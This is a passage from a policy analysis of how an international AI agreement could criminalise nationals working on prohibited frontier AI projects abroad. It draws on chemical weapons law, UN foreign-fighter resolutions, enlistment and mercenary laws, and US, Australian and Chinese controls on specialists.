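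In another respect, the chemical weapons record is too favourable a guide for AI agreements. Only four UN members remain outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Nearly everywhere else, a chemist who goes abroad to make weapons will be in a country that is itself obliged to stop him. If an AI agreement began with a dozen members, most countries would have no such duty, so the agreement would depend on its nationality clause from the start.

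### The conviction of Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government made into weapons and used against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s. In a note to the United Nations, the OPCW says that a court in The Hague convicted him in December 2005 of aiding and abetting violations of the laws and customs of war, and sentenced him to fifteen years. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because it found no proof that he intended genocide. Higher courts upheld the conviction in 2007 and 2009.

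The case did not test Article VII, because Iraq used the weapons years before the convention took effect and criminal law does not normally apply to earlier acts. Prosecutors relied on war crimes law instead. The case still shows that a state can convict one of its nationals for supplying a foreign government's chemical weapons programme, even if he never made or used a weapon. Because van Anraat was Dutch, the Dutch courts did not need universal jurisdiction, which lets a state try certain crimes no matter who commits them or where.

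War crimes law could apply to him only because Iraq had used the weapons, since no one can be an accomplice to a war crime that has not happened. A law under Article VII lets prosecutors act while a weapons plant is still being built. Members of an AI agreement who fear an irreversible disaster could not rely on a law that applies only after it happens, so their statutes would have to punish the prohibited work itself.

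In a Danish case from the same period, prosecutors charged Nizar al-Khazraji, an Iraqi general, over the gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurds. They relied on universal jurisdiction because he was a foreigner. He fled the country in 2003 while under house arrest, so the trial was never completed.

Convictions for work done abroad under the statutes that implement the convention are hard to find. The OPCW told the United Nations in 2011 that it knew of no state that had used such a statute to prosecute the use of chemical weapons under universal jurisdiction. British prosecutors brought charges under the 1996 act after police reported traces of ricin in north London, but those charges concerned conduct at home. Few citizens may have broken the rule, since hardly any country outside the convention has a programme for them to join, or some may have broken it without being caught. The lack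 of cases is consistent with either explanation, so it is weak evidence that the clause deters people.

### How other weapons agreements word the duty

The duty to punish nationals abroad is less common in arms control than the chemical weapons example might suggest.

| Agreement | Where the duty applies | Nationals abroad | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | Territory; "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | Not named | Not named; "any necessary measures" |
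| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | Territory; places under jurisdiction or control | Named, individuals only | Required |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), Article III | Territory; places under jurisdiction or control | Named, individuals only | Not named |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997), Article 9 | Persons or territory under jurisdiction or control | Not named | Required |
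| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | No place stated; laws must cover any "non-State actor" | Not named | Form of penalty for the main ban left to states |

The test ban treaty came out of the same Geneva negotiating forum as the Chemical Weapons Convention and borrowed its clause on nationals, including the limit to individuals. It requires members to prohibit their nationals from carrying out nuclear explosions anywhere but does not mention criminal law. It has never entered into force, so there is no record of how members apply it.

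The Mine Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated outside that forum, refers to activity by "persons or on territory" under a member's jurisdiction or control. Because it mentions persons separately, it is easier to argue that the duty covers citizens abroad than under MIRI's draft, but the wording does not settle the question.

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and vaguer than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its review conferences have encouraged members to cover nationals abroad where their constitutions allow it, but this encouragement isn't binding. The convention also has no counterpart to the OPCW that could press governments to pass implementing laws. CBW Events, which follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, attributes incomplete implementation partly to competition for parliamentary time and a lack of resources for enforcement. It reported that in August 2026,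 more than fifty years after the convention took effect, national implementation was still one of seven topics before a working group on strengthening the convention.

Resolution 1540 requires all states to ban non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to ban assisting or financing them. It binds every UN member and covers financing, which the nationality clauses do not mention. But it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state, so an engineer at a foreign government's weapons laboratory is not covered. An AI clause modelled on the resolution would cover rogue companies but not a project that a non-member government had authorised.

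### Defining the crime for AI

An AI agreement could adopt subparagraph (c) almost unchanged. Each member would make it a crime for its citizens, and for companies incorporated under its law, to do anywhere in the world what the agreement forbids member states to do. In MIRI's draft, Article VIII(4)'s ban on helping would then cover states' citizens and companies as well as the states themselves. Defining the forbidden activity clearly enough for a criminal court would be harder.

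The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It applies even to chemicals that are not on the convention's lists, which exist mainly to guide inspections. Sims stresses that national laws must include the criterion, because a law limited to the lists would let a chemist make an unlisted poison.

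A definition based on purpose works for chemicals because peaceful and military uses usually look different. The OPCW's kit suggests that traders alert the authorities when a buyer is unlikely to need the full quantity for peaceful purposes. Such a definition would work badly for frontier AI because hardly any developer intends to build something catastrophic. A company may want to build a better medical assistant, yet the training run that produces it can also produce the general abilities the agreement is meant to prevent. The definition would have to rest on quantity instead, like MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

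However, the quantity of computation depends on the whole project, and an individual defendant may not have known it. A chemist who makes sarin generally knows what it is, but an engineer who prepares training data for a foreign laboratory may have no idea whether the final run will use 10²³ operations or 10²⁵. The kit leaves the required state of mind blank in every offence, for each legislature to fill in, and in an AI statute that choice would decide many cases. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge, a laboratory could protect its staff by telling them nothing, but if carelessness were enough, junior employees could go to prison for their managers' plans. A sensible middle course would be to punish people who had good reason to suspect that the run was over the limit and went ahead without asking.

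The Schedule 1 rule could be a model for a simpler offence. Members could forbid their nationals to work on any training run above 10²² operations in a non-member state, whatever its purpose. MIRI's draft starts to require approval at that level, and nobody could approve or check a run in a non-member state. The prosecutor would still have to prove the run's size, but not its purpose. For chemicals, such a rule affects few people because few careers depend on making nerve agents outside the convention's members. If a country with a large AI industry stayed out of an AI agreement, the same rule could criminalise thousands of ordinary jobs held there by members' nationals.

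Research has no comparable measure, because a new training method cannot be counted in operations. The agreement would need a list of forbidden topics, which would quickly go out of date. Members of the chemical convention have been slow to write changes to their own list into national law. In 2019 they agreed to changes to Schedule 1, which took effect for all of them on 7 June 2020. By July 2025 the changes were part of national law in only 82 of the 193 members, including some where the update had been automatic. In the rest, prosecutors may have to work from the old list.

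National AI statutes could avoid that delay by referring to the agreement's current list instead of copying it. A citizen working on a project abroad could then become a criminal on the day the list changed, without having done anything new. A short grace period would give him time to learn of the change and leave the project, but he could continue working on it for those few weeks.

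## Bans on joining foreign armed groups as a precedent for bans on joining foreign firms

Governments have had little occasion to enforce the duty to punish people who leave home to work in a foreign chemical weapons plant, because few have done so. They have far more experience with people who leave to join armed groups. From about 2012, thousands travelled to Syria and Iraq, many of them to join Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized large parts of both countries. In September 2014 the UN Security Council ordered every state to make such journeys a crime.

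### What resolution 2178 requires

The UN Security Council's order on "foreign terrorist fighters" is in *Resolution 2178* (2014). The preamble defines them as people who travel to a state other than their state of residence or nationality to commit, plan, prepare or join in terrorist acts, or to give or receive terrorist training. The Council singled out Islamic State and other offshoots of al-Qaida, but the definition does not require membership of any group.

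Under paragraph 6, every state must have serious criminal offences for three kinds of conduct:

1. *Travel.* The offence must cover a state's own nationals who travel or attempt to travel for these purposes, and anyone else who sets out from its territory.
2. *Funding.* It must cover nationals anywhere, and anyone on the territory, who deliberately provide or collect money to finance such a journey, directly or indirectly.
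3. *Recruitment.* It must cover the same people if they deliberately organise or assist someone else's journey.

German data show why the travel offence needs to cover foreign residents as well as citizens. The government gave the Bundestag, the federal parliament, a breakdown of 480 people who had returned to Germany from Syria and Iraq, of whom 317 had German as their first or only nationality. A law limited to nationals would not have covered about a third of the group.

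The definition, however, leaves out people who travel to their own state of nationality, so paragraph 6 does not strictly oblige Germany to prosecute a Syrian citizen living there who goes to fight in Syria. The 480 included 36 Syrians and 9 Iraqis. For people with more than one nationality, the preamble urges states to take whatever action is appropriate, which is much weaker than an obligation. The gap would be wider in an AI agreement, because an engineer who leaves a member state for a foreign laboratory may well be returning to their own country. Drafters who borrow the resolution's wording should leave out the words "or nationality".

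Other paragraphs place duties on states along a fighter's route. A state with credible information about a suspected fighter must refuse that person entry or transit, though it need not turn away its own nationals or permanent residents. States must also give each other's terrorism investigations "the greatest measure of assistance", a firmer duty than the "appropriate" help that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires.

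### Why the offence begins at departure

Because attempting to travel to join a foreign armed group is itself a crime, the police can arrest a recruit at the departure gate, and the prosecutor has to prove only where he was going and why. The recruit is still on his home state's territory, and so is much of the evidence, such as his ticket, his messages to a recruiter and the friend who lent him money. Once he has crossed into Syria, his home state cannot arrest him, and most witnesses to what he does are there too.

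Proving why someone is travelling can be difficult, since a passenger to Istanbul may be a tourist. The police also need to know whom to stop. Resolution 2178 called on states to have airlines send passenger details in advance, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396* (2017) made this mandatory. It also requires states to develop the capacity to analyse booking records, to keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists, and to collect biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images. When the Council adopted it, the American delegate said the data would help identify terrorists unknown to the authorities, according to the meeting record, *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017).

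Resolution 2396 adds less on prosecution. It repeats the duty to establish the offences in paragraph 6 and "urges" states to develop strategies for investigating and prosecuting suspects.

Governments can also try to stop a particular person from leaving the country. Britain uses terrorism prevention and investigation measures, orders that can restrict where a suspect lives and deny him travel documents without a conviction. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, counted 29 such orders in eleven years in his *Annual Report 2022* and pointed to the resources each one takes. Two men who wanted to fight abroad absconded while under these orders, one in 2012 and one in 2013. Restraining the sixty researchers in the opening case would take more than twice as many orders as Britain made in those eleven years.

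### How many left and how many were convicted

When the Security Council adopted resolution 2178, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon cited an estimate of more than 13,000 foreign fighters from more than 80 states, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014). By mid-2019, more than 44,000 foreigners, including women and children, were recorded as having been with Islamic State. *Returnees*, Coolsaet and Renard's study of Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, reports that about 5,000 men, women and children had gone from Europe and that an estimated 1,500 had returned.

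At least 1,150 people left Germany, and more than 40% have come back, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *From Caliphate to Prison* (2025). Of the 480 returnees listed in the answer to the Bundestag, 324 had faced criminal proceedings and 133, a little over a quarter, had been convicted. An earlier answer gave 111 convictions, 119 open investigations and 122 that prosecutors had provisionally dropped, with the caveat that the German states sometimes report their cases late.

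Britain has convicted a much smaller share. Baroness Kennedy told the House of Lords that about 900 Britons joined Islamic State, also called Daesh, and some 425 have returned (Hansard, *Daesh Crimes*, 2025). She quoted a government answer that courts had convicted "over 32" of terrorism offences. That is about one returnee in thirteen. Cleverly (2023), then foreign secretary, told Parliament in a letter that most of the others who left had died or returned by late 2023, though up to a quarter might still have been in Syria.

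Even the British figure may overstate how often courts punished conduct abroad. Hall told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that government counts can include a returnee whose only proven crime was having instructional material on a phone (*Accountability for Daesh crimes*, 2024). His first report found about two successful prosecutions of returning fighters in each of the three years to 2018, according to The National (*Just one in ten returning foreign fighters face prosecution in UK*).

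These figures do not measure deterrence. They leave out people who stayed at home because of the new offence, and departures also fell because Islamic State was losing territory. The figures do give a rough idea of a traveller's risk of conviction. German courts convicted about 12% of all those who left the country, and British courts about 4%.

### Why prosecutors struggled

According to the *Overview and key findings* (2018) of the Coolsaet and Renard study, authorities did not systematically prosecute early returnees, partly because they judged them less dangerous and partly because the criminal codes made convictions difficult. This attitude changed after a returnee attacked the Jewish Museum in Brussels in 2014. Authorities remained lenient towards women for longer. According to ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, officials tended to see them as victims of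 manipulative men, and Germany began to prosecute them systematically only in 2018.

Later cases often failed for lack of usable evidence, a problem that the preamble to resolution 2396 acknowledges. Hall gave the committee the example of a fingerprint on the command wire of a bomb. A British defence lawyer would ask who found the wire and where, and if an ally's special forces found it, nobody would say so in court. Prosecutors cannot use intelligence reports instead, because British criminal trials exclude them. In France an investigating magistrate can use intelligence to build a case, but the Counter Extremism Project's *Prosecution of Returnees from Syria and Iraq in France* (2023) lists access to evidence and its use among the main obstacles there.

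The breadth of the offence also matters. American law punishes "material support" for a terrorist group, which Hall says could cover a woman who went abroad only to be with her husband while he fought. French courts can infer that people who associated with a terrorist were part of the same plot. Britain has no equivalent of either rule. France also tries defendants in their absence, some of whom may be dead, whereas a British court needs the defendant to be in the country.

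Police priorities reduced the number of cases further. Hall found that British counter-terrorism officers saw their job as managing risk at home, so they had little reason to spend months on a case against someone unlikely to return. The government also stripped many suspects of their citizenship, which keeps dangerous people out of the country but makes a trial at home less likely. If a government did this to an AI researcher, a nationality clause would also no longer cover her later work.

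Germany's better record is partly due to luck, because the roughly one million refugees it took in included both perpetrators and people who could testify against them. Kennedy counts eight people whom German courts have convicted of genocide or crimes against humanity. In *Accountability For Daesh Crimes* (2025), the committee found that Britain has convicted no returned Islamic State fighter of an international crime. The government replied that prosecutors can charge only where the evidence is admissible, reliable and credible.

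### The objection to vague offences

Resolution 2178 obliges every government to punish travel for terrorism but does not define terrorism. Martin Scheinin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objected to this at the time. States have never agreed on a definition, so each applies its own, and a government that calls its opponents terrorists can claim that the Council requires it to punish their travel. The offence also applies before anyone has done harm, so courts must judge what a traveller intended. Statewatch's *UN PNR for all* criticised the data rules, describing resolution 2396 as a mandate for worldwide surveillance and profiling of air travellers.

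Defenders can point to the safeguards in the texts. The Council said that counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights and refugee law, ruled out profiling based on discriminatory stereotypes, and limited the funding and recruitment offences to deliberate acts. Defenders can also argue for punishing the journey itself because the home state can seldom prove crimes that a fighter commits in Syria. This is a reasonable answer in a country with independent courts and a narrow terrorism law, but elsewhere the safeguards depend on the same government that wrote the definition of terrorism.

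In 2019 the British Parliament tried to get round the problem of proof by making it an offence to enter or remain in an area that the home secretary had designated. Prosecutors would then not have to show what a person did there. When Hall gave evidence in January 2024, no home secretary had designated an area. He suggested that ministers might not want to damage relations with whoever runs the territory. An AI law that made it a crime to work in a named country's laboratories would have the same diplomatic problem, and the country might be a major trading partner.

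An AI agreement could at least define its forbidden activity more precisely than the Council did, by setting a limit on computation. A court might still have to decide what the traveller knew about the training run.

### The ban on volunteers for Spain

European governments tried something similar during the Spanish Civil War. After the war broke out in July 1936, 27 states agreed not to intervene and formed a committee in London to oversee the policy. In February 1937 they agreed that each government would also stop volunteers from leaving for the war or crossing its territory on the way.

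The International Brigades, the foreign units that fought for the Spanish Republic, were already in action by then. Roughly 35,000 people from about fifty countries served in them during the war. Many British volunteers went to Paris on weekend excursions, which required no passport, and travelled on to Spain. Researchers could similarly fly to a conference in a third country and take up the job from there.

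Germany and Italy openly broke the ban even though they belonged to the committee. Germany kept its Condor Legion, an air force unit, in Spain. Italy sent tens of thousands of troops it called volunteers, and Italian divisions attacked at Guadalajara, near Madrid, less than three weeks after the ban took effect.

Laws that ban individuals from joining foreign armed groups do not work when a member government sends them itself. A member of an AI agreement could likewise lend researchers to an ally's project and describe them as private employees. If the United States or China did this, it could block any finding against itself under MIRI's draft.

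Switzerland stayed off the committee because of its neutrality but enforced its own ban on foreign military service. About 800 Swiss went to fight in Spain, and military courts convicted several hundred of them. A state can therefore punish returning volunteers without a treaty if it chooses to. Public support for the punishment may not last, however. The Swiss parliament annulled the convictions in 2009.

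### Enlistment laws and the mercenary convention

Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act 1870 makes it a crime for a British subject, at home or abroad, to join the forces of a foreign state at war with a country that is at peace with Britain. It also makes it a crime to leave the country intending to enlist, so criminalising departure long predates UN Security Council resolution 2178. The government announced in January 1937 that the Act applied to the Spanish Civil War, but it prosecuted none of the volunteers. The Act exempts anyone with a licence from the Crown, and some modern controls on technology specialists also allow exemptions by licence.

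The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against mercenaries in 1989. States that join must make it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, or to fight as one, and must extend their jurisdiction to offences by their nationals. The convention took effect only in 2001. Fewer than fifty states have joined, including none of the Security Council's five permanent members.

Even in those states, few fighters meet the definition. For armed conflicts, a mercenary must have been recruited specially to fight and must be motivated essentially by private gain, with a promise of much higher pay than local soldiers of similar rank. He must not be a national or resident of a warring party, or a member of its armed forces. A prosecutor must prove every element, including the motive. The host state can defeat the charge in advance by enrolling the man in its army or giving him citizenship.

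Although foreign laboratories would probably attract staff with very high salaries, a similar definition in an AI clause could fail to cover them. Many researchers would say, often truthfully, that they moved for the science, and the host state could make them civil servants. Drafters should instead base the offence on the work itself, which avoids both problems.

### What changes when the recruiter is an AI laboratory

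In some respects, an AI project would be easier to police than Islamic State. It would need far fewer recruits. Ban estimated 13,000 fighters fairly early in the Syrian war, while an AI project might need only some of the few hundred researchers commonly thought critical to frontier work. Many of these researchers are well known to their colleagues, who would notice if one moved abroad.

Under Resolution 2178, the UN Security Council can place foreign fighters, and those who finance or assist their travel, on its al-Qaida sanctions list. An AI agreement's technical body could similarly publish a list of outside projects that exceed the agreement's limits, and members could make it a crime to join any of them. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the defendant knowingly worked for a listed project, not how many operations its training run used. Because a company can quickly set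 up a new subsidiary, the list would also have to cover successors, as the Council does when it refers to "affiliates, splinter groups or derivatives".

The three offences in paragraph 6 would carry over unevenly.

| Offence in resolution 2178 | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling or attempting to travel | Leaving to join a listed project | The traveller can claim another destination or employer |
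| Funding travel | Paying relocation costs or an advance on salary | The project can pay from the host state |
| Organising travel or recruiting | Headhunting; arranging visas; inviting former colleagues | Recruiters who are foreign and work abroad are out of reach |

The recruitment offence may be most useful against former colleagues. If the first few emigrants are citizens of a member state and persuade others to follow, they commit the offence even though they now live abroad. They might ignore a ban on their own work but hesitate to get their friends into legal trouble.

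The comparison is weaker for the employer, because Islamic State had no lawful business that a recruit could claim to be joining. A foreign AI company may employ thousands of people on cloud services, translation or medical software, and only a few hundred on the prohibited training run. An offence as broad as material support would criminalise the company's accountants, while a narrower one would require proof of what each employee did. Listing the project instead of the whole company would be fairer, but the company controls the records of who works on it.

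A ban on travelling to join a foreign project is easy to avoid, since an engineer can improve the project's training code from home. A member state would therefore have to forbid the work itself as well as the travel, much as Security Council resolution 1718 covers services and advice to North Korea's weapons programmes. A remote worker is easier to prosecute than an emigrant, however, because she, her computer and probably her bank account are all in the member state.

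Officials would take the offence less seriously because joining a foreign firm involves no violence. European governments treated many early returnees from Syria leniently until one of them killed people in Brussels. A software engineer returning from two years at a foreign laboratory will look even less threatening. If the danger is as great as supporters of a treaty believe, waiting for an attack to change officials' minds would be too dangerous.

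An AI coalition would also lack the Security Council's backing. Resolution 2178 bound every UN member, so at least on paper a fighter faced similar laws at home, in transit and at his destination. A transit state outside an AI agreement could let a researcher change planes without questions, and the host state would probably have no similar ban.

The host government's attitude may matter most. Iraq's government was fighting the foreign recruits. Those who went home to Europe, mostly in 2013–2014 and early 2015, came back within reach of their own courts. A government that wants a frontier AI industry would instead offer foreign researchers visas, housing and perhaps citizenship. They might visit their families but would have little reason to return for good. The member state would have its best opportunity to act before they leave, although the right to leave one's country limits what it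 can do then.

At that stage a written warning could be more useful than an arrest. A member could write to a researcher who was considering a job on a listed project, naming the project and the penalty, much as the US Treasury wrote to Bobby Fischer. She could still leave, but if she took the job she could not later claim that she hadn't known it was forbidden.

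## Controls on specialists who work for foreign technology programmes

Working for a foreign company is legal almost everywhere, but a few governments already restrict what their specialists may do for foreign employers. The American rule on advanced chips is the closest existing model for an AI clause because it applies to skilled civilians in a commercial industry and covers Americans who live in China.

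### The American chip rule

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued rules to slow China's production of advanced chips. Most of the rules concerned goods, but *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* also required US persons to get a licence for certain work supporting Chinese chip production. Export law normally applies to products, but this requirement applied to people, so it covered an American engineer who repaired a Japanese machine used in that production, even if the machine contained no American technology and was therefore outside US control.

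BIS imposed the restriction on chip work without a new statute. Its regulations already barred US persons from supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction, and they let the bureau "inform" people, individually or by public notice, that a particular activity could amount to such support. BIS must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days. The restriction took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced it. A member of an AI agreement could give its own regulator the same power, which would provide a legal basis for warning letters to researchers considering foreign jobs.

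The current text is in the eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online edition of federal regulations. As of August 2026, it covered Americans who authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the item afterwards. "Items" in US export law include software and technical information as well as machines. A licence is necessary in three situations:

1. *Known advanced production.* The American knows that the item will help develop or produce chips at a plant that makes advanced ones. The plant's owner must have its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
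2. *Uncertain production.* The item is chipmaking equipment, material, software or technology of a listed kind, and the American does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips.
3. *Listed tools.* The item is one of the most sensitive machines. Delivering it needs a licence whatever its use, but servicing it needs one only at an advanced plant.

"Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so an engineer cannot protect herself by refusing to ask. Under the rule, she should check public information, market data and the customer's statements about its plans, and she can ask BIS for an opinion on a particular plant. The rule is stricter in the second situation, where her uncertainty is itself a reason to apply for permission. A similar rule in an AI agreement would solve the problem of a laboratory that does not tell its staff how large a training run will be, because staff who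 could not find out would need permission.

The rule covers only work directly related to supplying or servicing specific items, and it exempts clerical work. An American can therefore still work for a Chinese chipmaker, including in many management and recruitment roles. The older paragraph on weapons is much broader, covering "any contract, service, or employment" that a US person knows may assist nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, certain missiles, or military intelligence in listed countries. Drafters of AI agreements who want to keep a researcher out of a foreign laboratory would do better to copy the weapons paragraph, because much of what a researcher contributes is judgement about which experiments to run, and that would be hard to describe as an item.

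The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later narrowed the chip rule again. Its guidance in late October 2022 made clear that clerical staff could continue working, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) amended the rule to exempt people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese entity owns most of the company. A freelancer can therefore service a machine for a Dutch client without a licence but needs one to do the same job for a Chinese client. An AI agreement could similarly exempt people employed by companies in member states, since those governments would already supervise the employers.

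The regulation sets a presumption of denial for licence applications involving China, with case-by-case review in a few situations, such as when an uncontrolled product would do the same job. The licence requirement therefore works as a ban for most Americans at a Chinese advanced-chip plant.

### Who stopped work and who changed passports

Employers outside China responded fastest. Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew people from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. These companies acted before learning exactly which jobs the rule covered. They had a great deal to lose in the United States, so BIS did not need to find or prosecute any of the engineers.

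Americans employed by Chinese companies were in a harder position. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had become US citizens while working in Silicon Valley and then returned to China. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, described how they might have to choose between their citizenship and their job. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

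Three directors left the board of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes machines for etching chips, some months after the rule came in. Two of them, both US citizens, cited "personal reasons", according to Zhang in *Tech war*. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* reported that two executives also resigned, reducing the core technical team from nine people to seven. AMEC said the departures would not hurt its ability to innovate.

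Gerald Yin, AMEC's founder and chairman, stayed and changed his nationality. Yicai Global reported that the company's 2022 annual report listed him as a US citizen, the 2023 report gave no nationality, and the 2024 report listed him as Chinese. AMEC gave no reason, though many in the industry suspect the chip rule was the cause. In January 2026 the company disclosed that Yin would sell a 0.046% stake to pay taxes connected with the change, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026).

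AMEC thus lost several experienced people because of the rule but kept Yin, who mattered most. He had built the company in China after working at Intel and two American toolmakers, and he could regain the Chinese nationality he had once held. An American with no Chinese background would find it much harder to become a Chinese national, because China rarely naturalises foreigners. A nationality clause in an AI agreement would probably also be weakest against researchers who were born in the non-member state and have family and status there.

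It is hard to say how much the rule slowed Chinese chipmaking. By 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips, well inside the range that BIS wanted to prevent. But the rule on people began together with tight controls on machines and parts, so nobody can separate their effects.

### Systems that often say yes

Other controls require specialists to ask permission before they do the work. They are based on the assumption that much of this work is acceptable, and they let officials refuse the dangerous cases.

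| System | Who must ask | Work covered | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear assistance (10 CFR Part 810) | People and companies under US jurisdiction, at home or abroad | Helping to produce special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, outside the United States | General permission for most civilian work in listed countries |
| US defence services | US persons | Helping foreigners design, develop or operate military items | Limited exemptions for close allies |
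| Australian foreign work authorisations | Former defence staff; other citizens and permanent residents for some training | Work or training for foreign militaries and governments | Work for Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States |

Part 810 is the oldest of the three in substance. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material abroad without the energy secretary's authorisation. Ordinary power reactors use and produce such material, so the rule covers a large civilian industry. Companies deal with the rule routinely, and prosecutions are rare.

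One exception was Allen Ho, a naturalised American engineer who worked as a consultant for China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company. From 1997 to 2016 he recruited US-based experts to help it design reactor components and check its software, and he arranged their contracts, travel and pay. His offence was failing to ask for the Energy Department's authorisation, which would have made similar help legal. A court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*.

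The scheme lasted nineteen years. It ended after one of the experts, an engineer named Guey, admitted to internal investigators at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, that he had supplied sensitive information. King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* reports that the company called in the FBI, that Guey cooperated under a plea deal, and that prosecutors used a previously unused part of the nuclear rules. Ho's recruits still lived and worked in the United States, so investigators could easily reach them.

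### Project Raven

Specialists who had moved abroad received much more lenient treatment under American defence rules. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help build an intelligence agency. The US State Department approved the work on conditions, including a ban on targeting Americans. CyberPoint staffed the project, known as Project Raven, with more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. In late 2015 the Emirates transferred the project to a local company, DarkMatter. Some of the Americans left, and others moved to DarkMatter and continued the work.

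*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) explains why this turned legal work into a crime. CyberPoint's approval did not pass to DarkMatter, and CyberPoint told the staff they would need a new one. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke continued without one until 2019. They helped DarkMatter acquire and use tools that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to provide unlicensed defence services and to commit computer fraud.

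The men never stood trial. In a September 2021 agreement, they admitted the conduct, and prosecutors promised to drop the charges if they complied for three years. They paid between $335,000 and $750,000 each, lost their security clearances for life and accepted limits on future jobs, according to George Mason University. ITPro's *DoJ fines former intel operatives who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* noted that Gericke was by then a former US citizen.

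Van Grack and Folio attribute the leniency to the difficulty of proving that the men knew they were breaking the law, which a criminal case under the defence rules requires. The warnings from CyberPoint provided some of that proof, but the men could have replied that they had done similar work under a valid approval. Many other Americans on the project had done the same and faced no charges. The State Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but it had not done so when Van Grack and Folio wrote.

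When an AI clause took effect, almost everyone it covered would have been doing the forbidden work legally the day before. Members could reserve prison for people who ignored a personal warning and impose civil penalties on those who continued through carelessness. Members would also need to require a new permit whenever the employer or its owner changed. Otherwise, a laboratory could get approval for its foreign staff and then sell the whole team to a company in a non-member state.

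The case also shows that officials may know little about the work they license. They had approved a description of the project but had little view of what the team did in Abu Dhabi. According to former team members, the project was already targeting a human rights activist and collecting Americans' communications under CyberPoint, while the approval was in force. Disgruntled employees, campaigners and journalists later brought this to light.

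Congress responded in 2022 by limiting which foreign governments former intelligence staff may work for and requiring them to report such jobs. The law covers people because of what they once knew, so prosecutors don't have to show that each later task was a defence service.

### Australia's permits

Australia adopted the same approach on a larger scale after reports that former Western military pilots were training Chinese ones. Under a 2024 law, former members of the armed forces and former defence officials may need a foreign work authorisation before they work for a foreign military or government. Working without a required authorisation carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. The Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2026) says the law is not meant to stop former staff from working overseas.

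The permit process is fairly lenient. According to Piper Alderman's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets Act*, the minister weighs the applicant's past access to information, the foreign employer and the proposed job, and must refuse a permit if the minister reasonably believes the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. A permit lasts at most three years. The Australian Department of Defence says officials must let applicants respond to their concerns before refusing a permit or attaching conditions. It also reports a large number of applications. Applicants wait about 60 days, according to the department's *SAMS Navigating Foreign Work Authorisations Presentation* (2026).

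Parliament gave people time to comply by opening the scheme on 6 May 2024 but applying the offences only from 7 August, according to *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets legislation* (West, 2024). WorkSec (2026), a company that sells advice on complying with the law, reports that police laid the first charges in April 2026, against an army reservist in South Australia accused of working for a foreign military without a permit. One prosecution in twenty months is weak evidence of how many people ignore the scheme.

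An AI agreement could use most of this design, including the time limit and the right to reply, but defining whom it covers would be harder. A defence ministry knows whom it once employed and what they had access to. No government has a comparable register of people who know how to train a frontier model, and a company's former staff may include thousands who lack that knowledge. Members could require laboratories to keep such a register, which would fit the employment monitoring that MIRI's draft suggests.

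### China and Taiwan

China has joined the United States in applying such rules to civilian technology. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry barred Chinese citizens and organisations without a licence from giving "any substantial assistance or support" to foreign rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling, as translated in ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*. Rare earths are metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their processing. Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more* compared the clause to the BIS rules.

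China's version is broader than the American chip rule in one respect. The American rule applies only where an item is involved, whereas "substantial assistance" could cover anything useful that a metallurgist does for a foreign refinery. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* shows that the accompanying controls on technology define "export" to include teaching, consulting, joint research and employment. They exempt public-domain technology and basic scientific research, according to ReConnect China, and American export rules contain similar exemptions. An AI agreement with these exemptions would leave out a large part of the field, because developers have published so many of their methods.

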